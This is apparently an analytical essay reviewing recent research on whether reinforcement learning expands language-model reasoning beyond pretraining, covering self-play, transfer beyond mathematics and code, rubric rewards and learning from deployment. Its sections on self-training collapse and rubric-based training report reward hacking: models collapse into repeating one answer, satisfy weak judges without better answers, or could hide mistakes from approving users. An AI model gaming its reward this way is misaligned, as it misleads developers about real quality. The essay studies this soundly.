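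Reinforcement learning can achieve more with a little outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability and had it imitate a teacher model's solutions before applying reinforcement learning. They ran three rounds of this. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that models can move past their limits, but the new ideas came from the teacher.

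Models that use tools may be able to discover more for themselves. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. They describe this as a genuine expansion. But on mathematics, which the training did not include, the trained model gained three problems and lost three, so a difference of five to one could easily be due to chance.

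### New combinations of old skills

Making a model more reliable can give it new abilities. If a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reliably combining known steps counts as a new capability, even if the model has learned no new facts.

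It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills that it has only practised separately. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach this. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that, in a series of arithmetic tasks, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts only if the model had first imitated solutions to two-part problems. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model knew the individual skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems combining them, and models had almost no success on problems that needed a new strategy.

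Direct practice at combining skills works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 73.7% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 46.4% after training on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on puzzles about combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and used arrangements they had not practised. These results support a modest version of the third premise, in which models build on what they learned in pretraining and developers have to choose tasks that require the next step.

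### Open problems solved in 2026

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities that a model already has, models could still surpass people. In a million attempts, a base model might produce one proof that no human has written, and a proof checker could pick it out.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but objected, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which it rests. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best outcome under linear constraints. The algorithm is strongly polynomial,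 meaning that it is efficient and its number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

No human text contained these solutions, so AI has gone beyond what people had written. For the data wall, this matters more than whether a trained model can beat its base model at pass@256. But a finished proof does not show how much a better base model, reinforcement learning, or a very large number of attempts each contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same problem and the same amount of computation.

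### A model that sets its own tasks

With a proof checker, a system can generate many proofs from a small amount of human material. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started with. But a proof checker only evaluates proofs, so something else has to supply statements worth proving.

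Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write its own practice tasks in Python. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The model looks at a few earlier tasks and proposes a new one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the task.
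3. The system hides one part of the task, and the model tries to work it out. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer.
4. The model receives one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing them. If it solves a task in a fraction r of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − r, but it is zero if the model always or never succeeds. A task that it solves a quarter of the time therefore earns 0.75.

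The last rule keeps the tasks difficult but possible, much as an evenly matched opponent did for AlphaGo Zero. The researchers supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name refers only to these practice tasks, since the model was a pretrained Qwen or Llama that had already learned from human text.

Absolute Zero raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. The average of the two final scores was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written questions. The gain in mathematics looks less impressive compared with ordinary training, because a general Qwen model scored 38.4% after Absolute Zero, while the standard version, which its makers had trained to follow instructions, scored 37.0%.

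*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) later applied the pass@k test to two Absolute Zero models. The trained models scored higher at small k and the base models scored higher at large k, although the base models' lead was not statistically significant. The proposed tasks got harder during training, but there was no sign that self-play had extended the models' abilities beyond those of their base models. The largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues had found larger gains with a 14-billion-parameter model.

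Other systems use the same idea without Python. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved at mathematics, coding and following instructions by competing against itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists more than two dozen systems in which models produce their own practice, alone or with other models.

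### Why self-training collapses

Training would cost even less if models could also grade themselves. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each math question 32 times and rewarded the most common answer. At first this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on new tests.

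Then, on one large set of questions, accuracy collapsed after about 400–600 steps, just as the model's score for agreeing with itself rose sharply. The model had started writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This was reward hacking, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Developers can stop training before the collapse, but they need some questions with known answers to tell when to stop.

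In such a system, the tasks can be bad or the reward can be wrong. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Survive or Collapse*. They had a model write Python programs and predict their output, as in Absolute Zero. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In others, it admitted everything the system could read. The reward depended either on the program's true output or on agreement among 16 attempts. They repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language where every output is a single whole number.

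| Filter on tasks | Reward for solving | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | True output | Below 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Below 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

Every version learned with the filter on, even when the model graded itself. Without it, every Python version collapsed, even when answers were graded against the true output. The model had filled its training set with programs whose output could change from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn. Programs in the simple language could not vary in this way. There, rewarding the true output kept accuracy near its starting level, but rewarding agreement still led to collapse.

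Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, which seems right for their tasks but probably not in general. Shafayat and colleagues used well-posed questions from mathematics contests, which a filter for ambiguous tasks would presumably have let through, and their model still collapsed. A good filter may delay the collapse without removing the incentive to agree on a wrong answer.

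The filter also has to be strict. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that had failed the check, the gap between the model's agreement score and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions held up until they let through far more, so a developer who watched only the test results would have noticed the problem late.

Self-play therefore reduces the need for human-written questions, but the model still depends heavily on outside inputs. Absolute Zero relied on human text for its initial ability, on Python to reject bad tasks and check answers, and on its developers to choose the kinds of task. More computation can produce more practice within those limits, but not indefinitely. Even the stable runs of Pu and colleagues stopped improving because the model could invent only a limited number of new problems. To improve a model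 further, developers have to supply harder material, a better teacher or a new environment with its own reliable check.

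## Whether the gains reach beyond mathematics and code

The fourth premise is that the gains reach tasks no machine can check. People who defend it often conflate two claims. The first is that practice at mathematics and code makes a model better at work it never practised, which is called transfer. The second is that developers can extend checking to more kinds of work, so that models can practise those directly. Transfer would require no extra effort, whereas extending checking takes new effort in every field, and the results can only be as good as the check.

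### Early evidence from R1 and o1

DeepSeek tested R1 after each stage of its training, which separates the effect of reasoning practice from that of the other stages. The table uses figures from *DeepSeek-R1*. In the last two tests, another model compares answers to open-ended requests, and the score is how often it picks R1's.

| Test | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL | After imitating mixed examples | After final RL |
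|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Reasoning practice clearly helped with questions that have definite answers, but it raised the score on one of the two open-ended tests and lowered it on the other. The large gains on those two tests came in the final stage, when DeepSeek added general requests and used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Those gains may slightly overstate R1's improvement, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward on 66,000 comparisons that another of its models had made using ArenaHard's prompt format.

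OpenAI saw a similar split. Its trainers compared anonymised answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, and preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that includes subjects such as law and history, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of 57 categories. The gains seem to have depended more on whether a question had a definite answer than on its subject.

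### Controlled studies of transfer

R1 and o1 changed in several ways at once, so experiments that vary one thing at a time are better evidence. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, checking only its final answers, and two others to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

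The average score of the copy trained with reinforcement learning rose from 27.7% to 53.8% on four mathematics tests, and from 30.2% to 51.0% on four tests of science, programming, planning and medical knowledge. (The paper prints 60.0% instead of 51.0%, but that does not match the four scores.) On four tests that need less reasoning, such as following instructions, its average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%, while the averages of the copies trained by imitation fell to 29.0% or lower.

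The transfer is real, but a few tests account for most of it. The planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and the imitating copies did slightly better, so the base model was probably not giving its answers in the expected form. Among the less demanding tests, answering questions in a conversation improved from 10.0% to 28.2%, but following instructions improved by less than a point. All twelve tests can also be scored automatically. The results show that skill can spread to subjects a model was not trained on, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise.

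In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reused the mathematics data from this experiment and added a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. On many tasks outside mathematics, Qwen's and Gemma's performance changed in opposite directions. This may be partly because Gemma could already follow instructions and had less to gain from learning to answer properly.

Cheng and colleagues offer another explanation, that reinforcement learning strengthens the strategies that solve the practice problems and the model then uses them more often on tasks it represents in a similar way. This helps when a new task needs the same strategies and hurts when it needs ones that training has made rare. To look for this shift, they sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, although about 13% of the trained model's answers used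 a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts.

Pretraining also affects how well skills transfer between fields. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes training on 92,000 checkable examples from six fields. Training on other fields readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but logic, simulation and work with tables needed training of their own. The paper attributes this to pretraining text, which contains plenty of material on the first three fields and little on the others. If that is right, transfer will be weakest where human text is scarce, which is where developers would need it most.

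*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the fourth premise. It compares copies of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and whether the reward came from a verifier or a reward model.

| Practice | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
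| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practice at mathematics greatly improved open-ended answers, but the improvement seems to have a limit. A model that another group trained on 46 times as many checked questions reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Practice at conversation improved open-ended answers much more, and it improved mathematics and code almost as much as checked practice did. A base model starts out bad at conversation, so much of the early gain probably comes from learning to give a clear answer at all.

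The ranking held up when a different model judged the answers. However, the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and wrote no more than 3,072 tokens per answer in training, so a large reasoning model might transfer more of what it learns. The experiment also still depended on human data without a verifier, because the reward model had learned from a large collection of human preferences.

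### Transfer in longer tasks

Much of the recent work concerns agents, models that use tools to complete tasks with many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama in one of four simulated settings and tested it in the other three. In their first experiments, the model's scores in the unfamiliar settings fell as its score in the training setting rose.

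Training transferred best from settings that required long plans and gave the model a lot of information to sift through. Adding irrelevant details to a setting also improved results in other settings. Realism mattered less. Practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than practice in a simulated household did, even though the household tasks look more like the laboratory ones.

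Results with larger models have been more encouraging. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as work with spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, apparently because it had learned to check its work, a skill that is useful in any job.

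The results warrant caution, partly because the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data of this kind. They also had the model imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning, so some of its good habits may have come from the stronger model.

Another Surge AI experiment used reinforcement learning alone. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks, and it improved on all six outside tests. In one test, agents have up to ten hours to build a complete system, far more than any training task required. The model completed 5 of the 20 projects, up from 1 before training. Skill can therefore carry over to longer tasks, though in this case the transfer was within programming.

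### Extending the check

If transfer is limited, developers can try to find ways to check more kinds of work. The simplest is to have a model compare an answer with a reference solution, as DeepSeek did for some of R1's examples. This is useful even in mathematics. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports that Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of mathematical problems had a single numerical answer that fixed rules could check, and that models agreed well with one another when they had an expert's reference. But someone has to write the reference, and many tasks have no single right answer.

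Rubrics allow for more varied tasks. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight. A model then judges which items the answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied items. A rubric for a medical question might ask for the likely diagnosis, the warning signs and advice on when to see a doctor.

A model can learn to satisfy the judge without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and had a panel of three leading models recheck the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. In the medical run, the share of newly credited items that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. The judge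 often gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic.

With a stronger judge, the figure for medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But the rubric didn't capture everything that matters. Judges who used it preferred the trained model, while equally strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, so a model can score well by including more.

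*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random error. These include biases toward long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. Training raises the total score, but it may do so only by exploiting the biases, without improving the answers.

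DeepSeek had the same trouble with its helpfulness reward, so for R1 it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek wrote that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks "remains an open challenge". A reward that is safe for only a few hundred steps can refine a model's answers but cannot support the long training that worked so well for mathematics.

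Simulated workplaces allow models to be trained and scored on tasks closer to real work. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop for computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. Every attempt starts in a fresh copy of the shop. A model scores the result against an expert's rubric, mostly on facts it can look up, such as whether the agent noticed that a power supply was too weak. After training on 1,000 tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 passed 36.8% of new ones, up from 25.4%. It also gained 7.4 points on a separate retail customer service test.

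Building such environments by hand is slow, but AI can now do much of the work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how agents created files, databases and imitation software for thousands of professional environments that run locally and are easy to reset. Both projects still rely on a model as the judge, and a simulated customer may not behave like a real one.

### Tasks that cannot be repeated

Dwarkesh Patel's point that models need tasks they can restart is part of a larger argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which runs as follows:

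1. Models learn very little from each attempt, so they need thousands of attempts from the same starting point.
2. Live websites don't allow this, which helps explain the slow progress in computer use.
3. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company. The result may also take years to arrive, with no way to tell which decisions produced it.
4. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can therefore teach these skills only if it transfers very well. Otherwise models will have to learn from far less experience.

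The second step is the weakest, because Patel himself mentions other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of visual material in pretraining and the number of tokens video takes, about a million an hour. He also expects rapid improvement once AI can build accurate copies of common applications, and the work on MiMo suggests that this has begun. The third step is much stronger, because a developer can copy an email program but can simulate an election only as accurately as they can model the voters.

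According to Patel, the AI laboratories are betting that skills learned in training will transfer well enough to new jobs. A model that practises millions of tasks in thousands of varied environments should learn general skills, such as how to make progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. It could then pick up the details of a new job from what it reads and does there, without any change to its parameters.

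*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) notes that AI laboratories were paying for environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, and argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. Patel recalled a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain type of cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answered that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that employers value people because they don't need a new training programme for each small task.

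The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. As he acknowledges, teaching a common skill once can be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, and companies train capable employees for the same reason.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, has also become more optimistic in public. Patel's 2025 essay quotes him as moving slightly towards longer timelines because developers needed so many expert-written examples and environments. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion from September, he considered whether AI might master everything people put into an environment and still struggle in the real world. He thought this unlikely because "this kind of generalization" already occurs in practice with reinforcement learning.

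Millidge works on such models, so his view deserves some weight, and the experiments with agents support a modest version of it. They show skills spreading from office work to software, and from short programming tasks to long ones, but not to anything like winning an election. In the same discussion John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that models keep running into limits where their judgement is weak or they cannot check themselves well enough. Reinforcement learning has the least feedback to learn from in those areas.

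### Learning from deployment

As a remedy, Patel proposes letting models learn from the work they do for users. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computation goes to running models for customers, and almost none of that work improves the model. He imagines an agent that works alongside someone for a week and then receives a thumbs up or down. If the user approves, the developer would use self-distillation to pass what the agent learned to the base model. Each round would extend the model's skills to work slightly further from what it had practised.

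In a more speculative version, which Patel calls dreaming, the model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. He compares this to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that could probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours, because it played dozens of imagined games for every real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

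The programming tool Cursor already uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits its users accept. But all of these requests teach it the same narrow skill. Patel wants a model to learn different things from each job, and a week with one user might provide very little data for that.

The thumbs up is also a weak check, because a user may approve of work that contains hidden mistakes. A model trained on approval could learn to hide them better. Silver and Sutton's proposal to correct rewards with user feedback has the same weakness. Learning from deployment would give models experience that no simulation can provide, but it would not solve the problem of judging it.

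### Why finished models cannot settle the question

The scores of commercial models are hard to interpret because reinforcement learning is only one of many things that affect them. In the simulated computer shop, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22.1% of the tasks in its standard setting and 30.8% when allowed to think for as long as possible, which was the best result of any model tested in early 2026. The extra 8.7 percentage points came from inference-time compute, with no change to the model. Success also depended on habits that people easily take for granted, such as checking that results are complete. When asked for all of a product's orders in November, GPT-5.2 used a tool that returns at most ten results, received exactly ten, and did not look for more.

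Developers also change the base model, buy examples from experts and add mid-training, an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that mid-training affects transfer too. Models kept the skills it covered through later reinforcement learning on other tasks, but became much worse at skills it left out. A finished model may therefore do well on a task that looks unfamiliar because it was trained on something similar in a stage its developer never described.

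To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to test the same model before and after it, with the same tools and the same limit on thinking. The test would have to use work that was not part of any training after pretraining. If no machine can check the work, experts would have to judge it without knowing which version produced it. DeepSeek's stage-by-stage results for R1 come fairly close, but DeepSeek used a model as the judge, and R1 dates from January 2025.
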